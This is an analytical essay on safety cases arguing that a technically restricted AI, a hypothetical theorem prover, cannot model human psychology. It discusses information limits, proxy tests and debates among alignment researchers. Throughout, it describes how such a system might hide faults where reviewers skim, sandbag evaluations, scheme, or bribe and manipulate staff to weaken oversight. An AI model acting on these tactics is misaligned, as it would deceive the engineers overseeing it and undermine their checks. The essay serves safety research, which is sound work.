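# Inability arguments that a restricted AI cannot reconstruct human psychology

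## Why a safety argument would depend on an AI not understanding people

A restricted AI is a system whose developers limit its training data and inputs to a domain that excludes information about people. The usual candidates are mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering. The hope is that such a system could do valuable technical work without acquiring a human model, meaning any part of a system that lets it predict what people believe, want, notice or do. Without a human model, it would be ill-equipped to deceive or manipulate its users.

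The case for this arrangement's safety depends on the claim that the AI lacks knowledge of human psychology and could not work it out from the information it has. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system could not do the harmful thing even if it tried. Restricting the data is not enough to prove this, because technical material can carry traces of the people who produced it.

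A hypothetical company builds a theorem prover, a program that finds proofs of mathematical statements, and trains it only on machine-generated proofs and chip designs. The prover proposes a circuit and a proof that the circuit meets its specification. Human engineers accept or reject the design, because a proof cannot show whether the specification covered everything they care about.

Like most current AI systems, the prover is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. These are set by training, in which a program repeatedly gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights store what the network has learned and stay the same from one task to the next. When the trained network works on a problem, it also computes many intermediate numbers, called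 activations, which change with every input. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of new examples, usually to adapt the network to another job.

None of these numbers is labeled, so nobody can simply look up whether the prover contains a fact about engineers. Its ordinary output is not much help either, since a network can hold knowledge that its usual work never calls for. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for what a system knows, or could readily derive, but does not show in its ordinary output. A program that prints only proofs might have a good deal of it or none.

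### What ignorance would buy

Systems that do learn about people have become persuasive. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) collects evidence on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed human debaters 64% of the time by adapting its arguments to a little demographic information. In another, personalised conversations with a later version of the model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Both were controlled studies, with conditions very different from a sustained campaign against a wary target.

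Dassanayake and colleagues are concerned that a misaligned system, one pursuing a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, could target the staff of the AI company where it works. It might bribe or blackmail an employee who controls access to its weights, or persuade a whole team over many months that the safety checks are excessive. The researchers treat theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and anticipate the resulting behaviour, as essential to such attacks. To make an effective threat, for example, the system needs some idea of what its target fears.

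The fuller case for leaving human models out is older and starts from a more ordinary worry about checking work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level ability or better, that designs a new city's mass transit system. Its operators first run it on fictitious city data, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with sensible metrics and arguments. They must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes. Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it does, the design may look good because of what the system knows about the people judging it.

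A little arithmetic with the theorem prover shows the size of the effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted design is sound is

P(sound | accepted) = P(accepted | sound) × P(sound) / [P(accepted | sound) × P(sound) + P(accepted | faulty) × P(faulty)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 designs are sound and the engineers accept 57 of those. If the prover knows nothing about the engineers, the faults in the other 40 designs fall in arbitrary places, and the engineers accept 4 of those designs. The probability that an accepted design is sound is then 57/61, or about 93%. If the prover instead knows which parts of a circuit engineers tend to skim, and places its faults there so that 32 of the 40 pass, the probability falls to 57/89, or about 64%. The engineers are as careful as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is sound because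 the prover knows how they review.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the output and the human judgement that checks it (how much one reveals about the other). They compare it with an examination, which tests knowledge of the material when a student has studied the material but mainly tests the ability to pass when the student has studied past papers.

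The calculation assumes that something pushes the prover to use its knowledge to win acceptance. Without that push, the knowledge would not change the numbers. The push can also succeed when the system has no model of humans. If the engineers reject a design whose fault they notice, repair the prover and try again, then over many rounds they favour versions whose faults they miss. The prover's ignorance of people therefore makes the audit more independent, but not fully independent. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that this selection occurs, but think it less worrying than a system that itself optimises for approval, because the pressure is weaker and operates less often. That seems right for a handful of repairs, but less obviously right for a company that builds thousands of versions.

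The argument about manipulation extends the one about audits. Operators would disapprove of an AI hiding an activity, breaking into a secure system or manipulating them. All three are much easier for an AI with a good model of human psychology, because it can predict what mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. "Easier" is weaker than "essential", the word Dassanayake and colleagues use. The difference matters when inferring safety from ignorance, because the lack of a human model rules out manipulation only if manipulation requires one. If a model merely helps, its absence just lowers the risk. The case of the repeated repairs suggests that "easier" is the safer word for misleading output in general, while "essential" fits planned attacks on particular people.

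Kumar and Garrabrant also consider mistakes in building the system. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and they would rather that knowledge did not concern human preferences. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, for example, the system minimises what it should maximise. In a system that represents what people want, this might produce the opposite of what they want, whereas a puzzle-solver with the same error would be bad at solving puzzles. They also worry that outsiders might make threats against a system that cares about human values, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Finally, modelling people might create goal-directed subsystems, though they think this increases the risk only slightly.

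They do not present these arguments as decisive. It is hard to see how one would use a powerful system that knows nothing of human wishes, because somebody must first turn each useful task into a specification that does not mention those wishes. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Modelling humans may also be the best way to do many jobs well. They advise deciding early whether to model humans, since it should be done very well or not at all.

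### Proposals for building one

An earlier form of the idea appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. It describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talk of inner mental states. Such a system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. The entry sketches two designs. One detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and diverts it to the approved models. The other does not improve itself, runs a known algorithm and has capabilities its designers have limited from the start. A restricted AI is nearer to the second, but today's developers do not know the algorithm that a trained network implements, so they cannot determine its limits from the design.

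In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the idea too improbable to deserve attention while more urgent problems remained. He doubted that developers would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its developers could more or less control until it began to think about people. He thought such a failure would indicate something deeply wrong, which would cause trouble one way or another. His objection is stronger against anyone who offers an AI's ignorance of people as a complete solution than against someone who wants an additional barrier in case developers have less control than they think.

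In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed the version of this idea that people now usually discuss. He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network is computing, to make sure it is not modelling anything outside its sandbox. He reasoned that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

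Hubinger included the tools because he did not expect the training data to be enough. He thought it likely that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would pursue goals such as acquiring resources that put it at odds with people. The sandbox condition also leaves a gap even when it holds, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still build another model that considers things outside it. He therefore wanted the tools to ensure also that the network either runs no internal search for ways to reach a goal or runs only a short-sighted search that ignores later consequences. The safety of his proposal depends on somebody being able to read a network's reasoning well enough to notice when it breaks these conditions.

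He was more hopeful than Kumar and Garrabrant about how useful a STEM AI could be. Problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology are purely technical, and solving them could bring enormous economic and medical benefits. But a STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, since its own safety comes from not thinking about humans or what they want. It might even help others build more dangerous systems sooner.

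### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In Hubinger's proposal, people watch the system's reasoning. A central question in a February 2021 conversation between Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind was whether people can also correct that reasoning without giving the system the knowledge it is supposed to lack. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

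*Thoughts on Human Models* had said that human modelling is very close to human manipulation in the space of possible designs, but not quite how to measure that closeness. By then, Garrabrant had clarified that he meant how similar the two look to an observer. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models humans in order to manipulate them from one that models them for a legitimate purpose. On this view, the reason to exclude all human models is that an overseer could not exclude only the manipulative ones.

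Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but was more optimistic about oversight. He preferred to rate how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, and held that its place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on who supplies the feedback. A system for designing transistors will learn mostly about transistors even if the feedback comes from people. Garrabrant answered that human feedback matters when people judge how the system reasons. Shah accepted this, saying that feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans, because a circuit either works or it does not, but that feedback on the reasoning process conveys what people regard as good reasoning, so a system trained on it will pick up information about them. He guessed that this might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold, a number he said he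 had made up, but that the difference would be negligible for a sales system, which would already contain a great deal of it.

The theorem prover learns little about engineers who report only whether a chip passed its tests, but if they score the prover's intermediate steps for clarity, it learns what they find clear.

Shah based his main objection on the same fact in a written summary of the conversation. If human oversight of a system's reasoning teaches the system about humans, a developer who insists on keeping it ignorant of them must give up oversight that could plausibly make it much safer. Garrabrant replied that a system that must discover how to reason without human guidance may come to reason in an alien way that nobody understands, while one that learns to reason from people may become impossible to check for manipulation. He was not sure which risk was worse, and argued that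 researchers should work on both approaches, particularly since they had neglected the one without human models. Shah still thought the approach with oversight was far more likely to succeed, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

The objection applies to oversight that feeds back into training, as when developers train on what Hubinger's tools reveal or discard one version after another until the tools reveal nothing. Reading a network's activations doesn't change its weights, so the tools alone would not teach a STEM AI anything.

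Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat more capable than humans would be unable to turn on its operators, because it would lack a model of them. But he was much more frightened of this approach than of the alternative if the AI was vastly more capable. If such a system had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including humans, and it might learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant, who defended the approach, did not dispute this and said he did not want anyone to rely on it forever, so he too treated the AI's ignorance as holding only for a limited range of capability.

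### Not knowing, not being able, not wishing

A developer who wants to rely on an AI's ignorance of people would make that claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six industries in the United Kingdom already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers might write them. The developer names the outcomes that must not occur and argues that their probability is below an acceptable threshold, for instance 0.1%. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause such an outcome in any realistic setting, even without supervision. In a control argument, the claim is that the measures around the system would stop the outcome. In a trustworthiness argument, it is that the system could cause the outcome but will reliably behave as intended.

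This scheme helps to separate three claims that people often confuse when discussing restricted AI: that the system does not know how people think, that it cannot use what it knows, and that it does not want to use it. Suppose the prover has learned that engineers seldom inspect a chip's clock circuitry. The claim of ignorance is then false, even if every design so far has been honest. The company may still be able to show that the prover cannot use this fact, perhaps because an automatic test examines every clock circuit, which is an argument from control. Or the prover may plan too poorly to exploit what it knows. Like the claim of ignorance, this is an argument from inability, but it concedes that the prover has the knowledge. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a system with a sophisticated theory of mind and limited planning might still manipulate people effectively in short interactions.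 Finally, the company may believe that the prover has no inclination to hide faults. Its evidence would come from the prover's conduct, including its response to staged opportunities to misbehave, and such evidence is unreliable if the prover can recognise a test.

What follows concerns only the claim that the prover is ignorant of human psychology. This claim is attractive because it holds regardless of the prover's goals: if the prover cannot predict what engineers will overlook, it cannot plan to exploit their oversights. But good conduct does not establish ignorance, because a prover that has never exploited its reviewers would have the same record whether it was ignorant, incapable or uninterested.

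The phrase "latent knowledge" can be confusing here because Clymer and colleagues use "eliciting latent knowledge" for a type of trustworthiness argument. Someone making this argument claims that a system would internally represent whether its actions are safe, then tries to show that the system believes they are harmless. This works only if the knowledge is present and legible, whereas an inability argument about human psychology depends on the relevant knowledge being absent. If an instrument finds nothing inside the network, someone arguing for trustworthiness will look for a better instrument, but to someone arguing for inability the result looks like success, even when the instrument is at fault.

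## Stating exactly what the system is claimed not to know

Nobody could test the claim "The prover does not know human psychology," because psychology includes everything from the fact that people get tired to the order in which one engineer reads a circuit diagram. Suppose the prover lays out its circuits in a way that engineers find easy to follow. A critic could call that knowledge of people and the company could call it good engineering, and the claim is too vague to settle the disagreement.

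Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The company needs such a statement and bears the burden of proof. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, hold that a system should be presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly otherwise. They also ask for the argument's scope, the conditions under which it holds. For the prover, the scope would include who the engineers are, what they see of each design and how long the claim lasts.

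### Four levels of knowledge about people

A scale makes the claim easier to pin down.

| Level | What the prover could work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Somebody built it and uses its output | The specifications serve a purpose outside the chip |
| General traits | How people tend to think and err | People check familiar-looking material less carefully |
| Reviewers' habits | What this group of engineers does | These engineers seldom inspect clock circuits |
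| Steering | Forecasts good enough to change what the engineers accept | A fault here will pass, but the same fault there will not |

Ignorance at one point on the scale does not imply ignorance at another. A system that has never heard of people could still steer them. The prover might learn that designs with a certain layout are accepted, without any idea that somebody is reading them. It would then treat acceptance as another property of a circuit, like power consumption. The prover might also know that it has makers but have no idea what they overlook.

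A safety argument for the prover must rule out steering, because in the earlier calculation it was forecasts of what the engineers would miss that reduced the value of their approval. Knowledge of the prover's makers or of general human traits would matter only if it helped the prover make such forecasts. The company should avoid promising that the prover lacks this knowledge, since each further promise is another claim a critic could refute.

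The claim has to allow for the prover having a small amount of information about the engineers' decisions, and specify how much. Engineers accept designs partly because the designs are good, so a prover that knows a circuit will overheat can predict that they will reject it. It would have to be ignorant of chips to be unable to make such predictions. The specifications also contain some information about the people who wrote them, as Kumar and Garrabrant noted of puzzles. And a test on a finite number of decisions cannot distinguish no information from very little.

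### Where companies now draw the line on manipulation

The obvious place to look for a limit is in the frameworks AI companies publish, which list the capabilities they regard as dangerous. Google's is the most explicit. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially.

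Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against the manipulation level. In a separate study, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes, randomly assigned the participants to one of two forms of AI steering or to a comparison group without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again.

Other companies have no such level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The last of these covers manipulation. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that such systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It expects that this argument may at first rely heavily on the systems' limited capabilities, and may later need evidence that they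 are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked four risks, including persuasion. The 2025 version tracks three areas and leaves persuasion out. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research category.

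None of this gives the company a usable limit, so it has to set its own. Google's manipulation level concerns models that change people's minds over a series of interactions. The prover only hands over a circuit and a proof, and it could be far below that level and still know where to hide a fault. Google's level for stealth and situational awareness comes closer. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its deployment setting, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. But Google uses this level to decide when to begin regular risk assessments, and does not define it as a quantity that could be measured in a prover.

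### A limit in bits

Suppose the engineers accept 80% of the proofs the prover submits. All figures in this example are invented and replace the earlier ones. The company counts only proofs that an automatic checker has found valid, so the engineers' rejections reflect their judgement of the design, not errors of logic.

The natural unit for the limit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens. An acceptance therefore carries about 0.32 bits and a rejection, being rarer, about 2.32. The uncertainty of a decision is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs:

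H(decision) = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits.

This is less than one bit because somebody who always guesses "accept" will be right four times in five. A forecaster who knows only the 80% rate removes none of the 0.72 bits, and one who foresees every decision removes all of them. For anyone in between, the amount removed is the uncertainty before the forecast minus the average uncertainty left after it:

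I(decision; forecast) = H(decision) − H(decision | forecast).

This is the mutual information from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits. The company claims that no forecast anyone could obtain from the prover removes more than an average of 0.05 bits of uncertainty per decision.

Suppose, for example, that the prover can sort its designs into two equal piles, one with designs that are more likely to pass. If it wanted approval, it could then submit only designs from that pile.

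| Accepted in the likelier pile | Accepted in the other pile | Bits removed | Rejection rate if it submits only the likelier pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| 85% | 75% | 0.011 | 15% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.047 | 10% |
| 95% | 65% | 0.112 | 5% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.236 | 0% |

The limit of 0.05 bits is only about 7% of the total uncertainty, yet a prover that used nearly all of the 0.05 bits could halve its rejection rate. Whether the company can accept that depends on what other safeguards protect users from a faulty chip. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, likewise treat the acceptable level of risk as a judgement that somebody must make outside the safety case. They express it in words because they think a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than anybody can yet deliver. The 0.05 bits measure only how well the prover can forecast,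 so the company would still need to argue that forecasting of this quality is harmless enough.

Because the limit is an average, the same 0.05 bits would also allow the prover to recognise about one design in seven as certain to pass, while knowing almost nothing about the rest. If those designs included the ones with dangerous faults, the limit would give little protection. The company should therefore apply it separately to each kind of design in which a missed fault would be serious.

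### How an inability argument runs

Once a limit is set, the company can begin to argue that the prover stays below it. Clymer and colleagues compare an inability argument to the claim that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. In their standard version, a red team, which plays the attacker, first lists the strategies by which the system, or a person using it, could cause the unacceptable outcome if the system were unrestricted. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. For a strategy of surviving and making money on the internet, a proxy task might be to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

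The developer must then show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on examples of success, and that such fine-tuning reliably brings out an ability where one exists. The system must also keep failing for as long as it is in use. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that cannot develop a biological weapon at first, but infers missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The red team must also be roughly as good at finding strategies as the users and the system, because a strategy the red team misses will have no proxy task.

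They rate this argument as potentially strong enough to stand alone, but weak in scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, which would make the argument false. Restricted AI is an attempt to avoid this problem, in the hope that the prover can get much better at mathematics without getting better at predicting engineers.

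Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), set out the same reasoning as a tree, using a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Their example is a claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Each broad claim rests on narrower ones, until the narrowest can be supported directly by evidence. The two main ways to support a claim with those below it are decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and relies on a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and relies on a side-claim that the two are similar enough. The template also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

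The tree first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Under conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

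Next, capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant must exploit a practice system to find a hidden string, replace the real attack. The pass mark comes from the scores of people with known skills, and the system crosses the threshold if it raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Finally, a claim about the system's score on a particular test replaces the claim about its ability. This replacement assumes that the testers drew out the system's full ability. They might have tried too little, or the system might have been sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

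Goemans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. One defeater they list is the commercial incentive to choose tasks that the system does badly. Several side-claims have no supporting evidence, including the claim that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important ways for a test to miss an ability. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the branch of the argument that covers them relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline.

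They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest probabilities as a topic for later work. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation that produces a probability. Its designers draw a graph showing how the relevant abilities depend on one another, and write tasks to measure them. They run the tasks, turn each result into a probability that the system can do the task, and combine these into a probability that it has the dangerous ability at the top of the graph. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions that the graph omits no relevant ability, that the tasks cover the graph and resemble real use closely enough, and that the testing comes close to showing the most the system can do.

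Balesni and colleagues write about scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer can argue that the system cannot scheme, or that it could not cause the harm in question even if it did. The first argument could work at the level of makers, because a system can scheme only if it realises that somebody with opposing goals oversees it. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, makes this kind of argument for Gemini models. It tests whether a model can work out its own situation and reason its way round oversight, and treats failure as strong evidence that the model could not scheme successfully.

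For the prover, inability to cause the harm is a better claim than inability to scheme. Chip designs contain hints that the chip has a designer and a purpose, and these hints are hard to remove. More importantly, Balesni and colleagues concede that a system that cannot scheme may still do damage, for example if somebody has fine-tuned it to insert vulnerabilities into code. Repeated repairs to the prover could likewise lead it to produce misleading designs without scheming.

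### The tree for human psychology

Rebuilt for the prover, the argument consists of a top claim and five claims that support it.

1. For this group of engineers and over the stated period, no forecast that anyone could obtain from the prover removes more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty about a decision.
2. The red team has found the main strategies for getting a faulty design accepted, such as placing the fault where engineers seldom look or making the design resemble ones they trust.
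3. Each of these strategies needs forecasts better than the limit allows.
4. On a proxy task, the prover's forecasts stay below the limit.
5. The testers have drawn out both the prover's stored knowledge, which its weights already encode, and its derivable knowledge, which it could work out while running.
6. Nothing that reaches the prover during the period will teach it more.

Some of this is easier than in cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues must split cyber risk into a list of scenarios, which may be incomplete. The prover can only know something by storing it or deriving it, so splitting its knowledge into these two categories leaves nothing out.

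The third claim, that every strategy needs good forecasts, has an obvious exception. A prover could keep submitting variants of a faulty design until a tired engineer lets one through. This requires no knowledge of people, so the company needs some other defence, such as a cap on resubmissions.

The proxy task transfers worst. In cybersecurity, experts know roughly what an attack involves, and a system that cannot find a weakness in a practice program probably cannot find one in a power station. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps required to steer a reviewer. The standard tests of theory of mind use short stories in ordinary language about what a character believes. A prover that has never seen English would fail them all, even if it knew exactly which circuits the engineers skim. The reasoning about the easiest risk models fails for a similar reason, since it assumes that what is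 easy for people is easy for the system. The prover may be very bad at guessing where a child will look for a lost toy but very good at guessing which layouts get approved.

The remedy is to make the proxy task as close as possible to the harmful one. The company can show the prover old designs in its own notation and ask which ones the engineers accepted. Clymer and colleagues recommend proxy tasks because testing directly whether a system can build a biological weapon would be dangerous, but predicting decisions that engineers have already made harms nobody. However, a program that only writes proofs has no obvious way to report a prediction. Until testers give it one, its failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer, and the training they use to do this may itself teach the prover about the engineers.

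Monitoring also transfers badly. The cyber template relies on people to watch for novel attacks after release. Here, the company would ask the engineers, but if a novel way of steering them had worked, they would be satisfied with the design.

### Absent information and unextracted information

A prover that cannot predict the engineers may lack the necessary information, or it may have the information but be too weak to extract it. The two cases look the same in a test, but greater capability alone could fix only the second.

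Encryption shows the difference between information that is missing and information that is hard to extract. If the sender scrambles a message with a random key as long as the message, uses the key once and destroys it, the remaining text is compatible with every message of that length. No computer can recover the original because the information is not there. Most ordinary ciphers use a short key, and the scrambled text usually determines the message. An eavesdropper fails only because the search takes too long, and a faster computer or a better method could change that.

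The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states the first case in general form. Let X be everything that ever reaches the prover, including its training data, its inputs and any feedback, and let R be the engineers' reviewing habits. For any computation f, however powerful,

I(f(X); R) ≤ I(X; R).

Computation can make information easier to use, but it cannot create more. If X contains nothing about the engineers' habits, the prover can compute nothing about them, however capable it is. If X contains a good deal about them, the inequality gives no protection, and the company is relying on the prover being too weak, for now, to extract it. Any improvement to the prover could then make the claim false.

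Clymer, Goemans, Balesni and their colleagues rest their arguments mainly on tests, but tests alone cannot show which of these situations the company is in. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* therefore advises less confidence in such an argument as test results approach the danger threshold. Balesni and colleagues briefly mention arguing from a model's architecture and training data instead. For example, one could conclude without testing that GPT-2, an early text-only language model, cannot process audio. They consider this example trivial, and it would be far harder to make such an argument about what chip designs reveal about their reviewers.

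A sound argument from absence still holds if the system becomes better at reasoning, but not if it gains more access. Balesni and colleagues point out that a highly autonomous system might acquire means that nobody intended to give it. A prover that could open a network connection would no longer have the same X. Access also increases, though by less, if the company reports the engineers' decisions back to the prover, because each report can deliver up to 0.72 bits about them.

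The inequality also restricts only what the prover can learn from data, and some conclusions about people may not require data. A sufficiently good reasoner might deduce that any reviewer with limited time must skip something, and that it makes sense to skip the parts that rarely contain faults. The case that the prover lacks knowledge is therefore stronger for the habits of particular engineers, which are largely accidents of their training and history, than for general traits. The company could reasonably claim that the prover has no data about how the company's reviewers work, and reserve part of the 0.05 bits for what the prover could guess about reviewers in general.

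## What the training data can and cannot rule out

The company's best argument is the data processing inequality, which implies that no computation on the prover's data can add to the information the data contain about the engineers. The proof is short and shows what the company would have to establish.

Let R again be the engineers' reviewing habits and X everything that reaches the prover, and let W be the trained weights. The company assumes that the habits can affect the weights only by way of X:

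R → X → W.

The information that X and W jointly hold about R is the same whichever of the two one counts first:

I(R; X) + I(R; W | X) = I(R; W) + I(R; X | W).

The bar means "given", so I(R; W | X) is the information about R that the weights would add for someone who already had X. Under the company's assumption, this term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(R; W) ≤ I(R; X). The same reasoning shows that any forecast the prover makes contains no more information about R than the weights do. Random choices during training do not affect this result, provided they have no connection with the engineers.

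The result depends on what the company counts as part of X, which should include its decisions about the prover's design as well as the training files. If the company trains 1,000 versions and keeps the one whose circuits the engineers like best, that choice can carry up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information about the engineers, even if no version received a report of their decisions.

Ten bits of information can affect many decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has 64 blocks and the engineers always skim the same one. Identifying that block takes 6 bits, and a prover that has them can use them on every design it submits. The limit of 0.05 bits applies to each decision, so one small leak could break it every time. To derive the limit from the inequality alone, the company would have to show that X carries no more than 0.05 bits in total about the engineers' habits, which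 is far less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

The company cannot measure the mutual information between its training data and its engineers' habits, because mutual information describes how two things vary together over many cases, and the company has only one team and one body of data. It could train a second program to guess the habits from the data, but if it guessed badly, the fault might lie only in the program. The company can instead argue from where the data came from. If somebody with no connection to the engineers writes a program that derives theorems from axioms by random search, the proofs carry no information about how those engineers review. This argument is harder to make for chip designs. Even if the company finalizes the training data before it hires a new team, the new engineers probably learned to review circuits from the same textbooks as the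 people who drew the designs, so the designs still carry information about the new team.

Noise can reduce how much information leaks. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms* describes a stronger form of the data processing inequality, in which a sufficiently noisy step reduces the information by at least a fixed factor.

The factor in that 2021 paper depends on how noisy the step is. If the company had to report the engineers' decisions to the prover, for instance, it could flip 30% of the reports at random. At the earlier acceptance rate of 80%, each report would then carry about 0.08 bits instead of 0.72. But the noise averages out over several hundred reports.

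### What a learner can work out for itself

The inequality sets no useful limit on knowledge of traits that all people share. In the theory behind it, only something that could have turned out otherwise carries information. A universal trait does not vary, so a system that discovers it gains zero bits.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same oddity in AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without any human games. By standard measures of information it learned almost nothing, although its weights hold megabytes of strategy. They explain that these measures assume unlimited computing power. For an observer with that power, the rules already determine every good move, but a real learner has to work the moves out and knows more afterwards.

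Likewise, if the prover deduced something about hurried reviewers, it would have gained nothing by the standard measures, but the conclusion could still be useful to it.

How much a learner can extract from the traces in its data also depends on its computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Three of the rules are equally simple to write down, but the models learned to predict one almost immediately, made no progress on another, and kept improving on the third as they received more computation. A trace of the engineers that today's prover cannot distinguish from noise might be like the third case, and a larger prover might learn to extract information from it.

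In a related experiment, researchers hid some of the starting cells. To predict the outcome, the models had to infer what the hidden cells contained, which took computation that grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The program that generated the data did not need to make these inferences. This is some evidence against the idea that a system trained to predict circuits will learn only about circuits. If a designer's habits help determine the next part of a circuit, inferring those habits makes that part easier to predict.

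### Traces of people in technical data

Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human Models* that their own proposal has this problem. They also admit that it is difficult even to specify a transit system without modelling the people who will ride on it. Puzzles reveal more about people when they are adapted to represent human problems, and the essay mentions research on recovering people's preferences from the state they have left the world in.

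Chip designs offer plenty of examples.

| Trace in the data | What a learner could infer from it | Level of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problems: many circuits for radios and payments, few for anything useless | What the makers value | Makers |
| Units: clock circuits that count 60 seconds, 60 minutes and 24 hours | The makers keep a fixed daily cycle | Makers |
| Notation: designs divided into small, named blocks | Readers can keep track of only so much at once | General traits |
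| Ergonomic dimensions: sound sampled 44,100 times a second, screens with three colours | The limits of human hearing and sight | General traits |
| Image compression that discards fine colour detail | What viewers fail to notice | General traits |
| Test points added to some blocks but not others | Where engineers expect trouble | Reviewers' habits |
| Faults that remain in approved designs | What reviewers miss | Reviewers' habits |
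| Human feedback: reports of acceptance and rejection | Which designs will pass | Steering |

Most of these do not weaken the company's claim, since knowing the upper limit of human hearing does not help anyone hide a fault in a circuit. The last three rows do, and the one about surviving faults is easy to overlook because it involves no feedback. Suppose the company trains the prover on its past products, and clock circuitry makes up 5% of an average design but contains 30% of the faults that got through review (these numbers are invented). A prover that merely imitates past designs will tend to put its faults in the clock circuitry too, even if it has no goal and no information about reviewers.

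Many faults may survive review in clock circuits because reviewers skim these circuits, or because the circuits are hard to design. To tell which, the prover would need to know how many faults the designs had before review. The company can therefore make the surviving faults much less informative about reviewers by keeping rejected drafts out of the training data, and it can remove more of this evidence by correcting the known faults.

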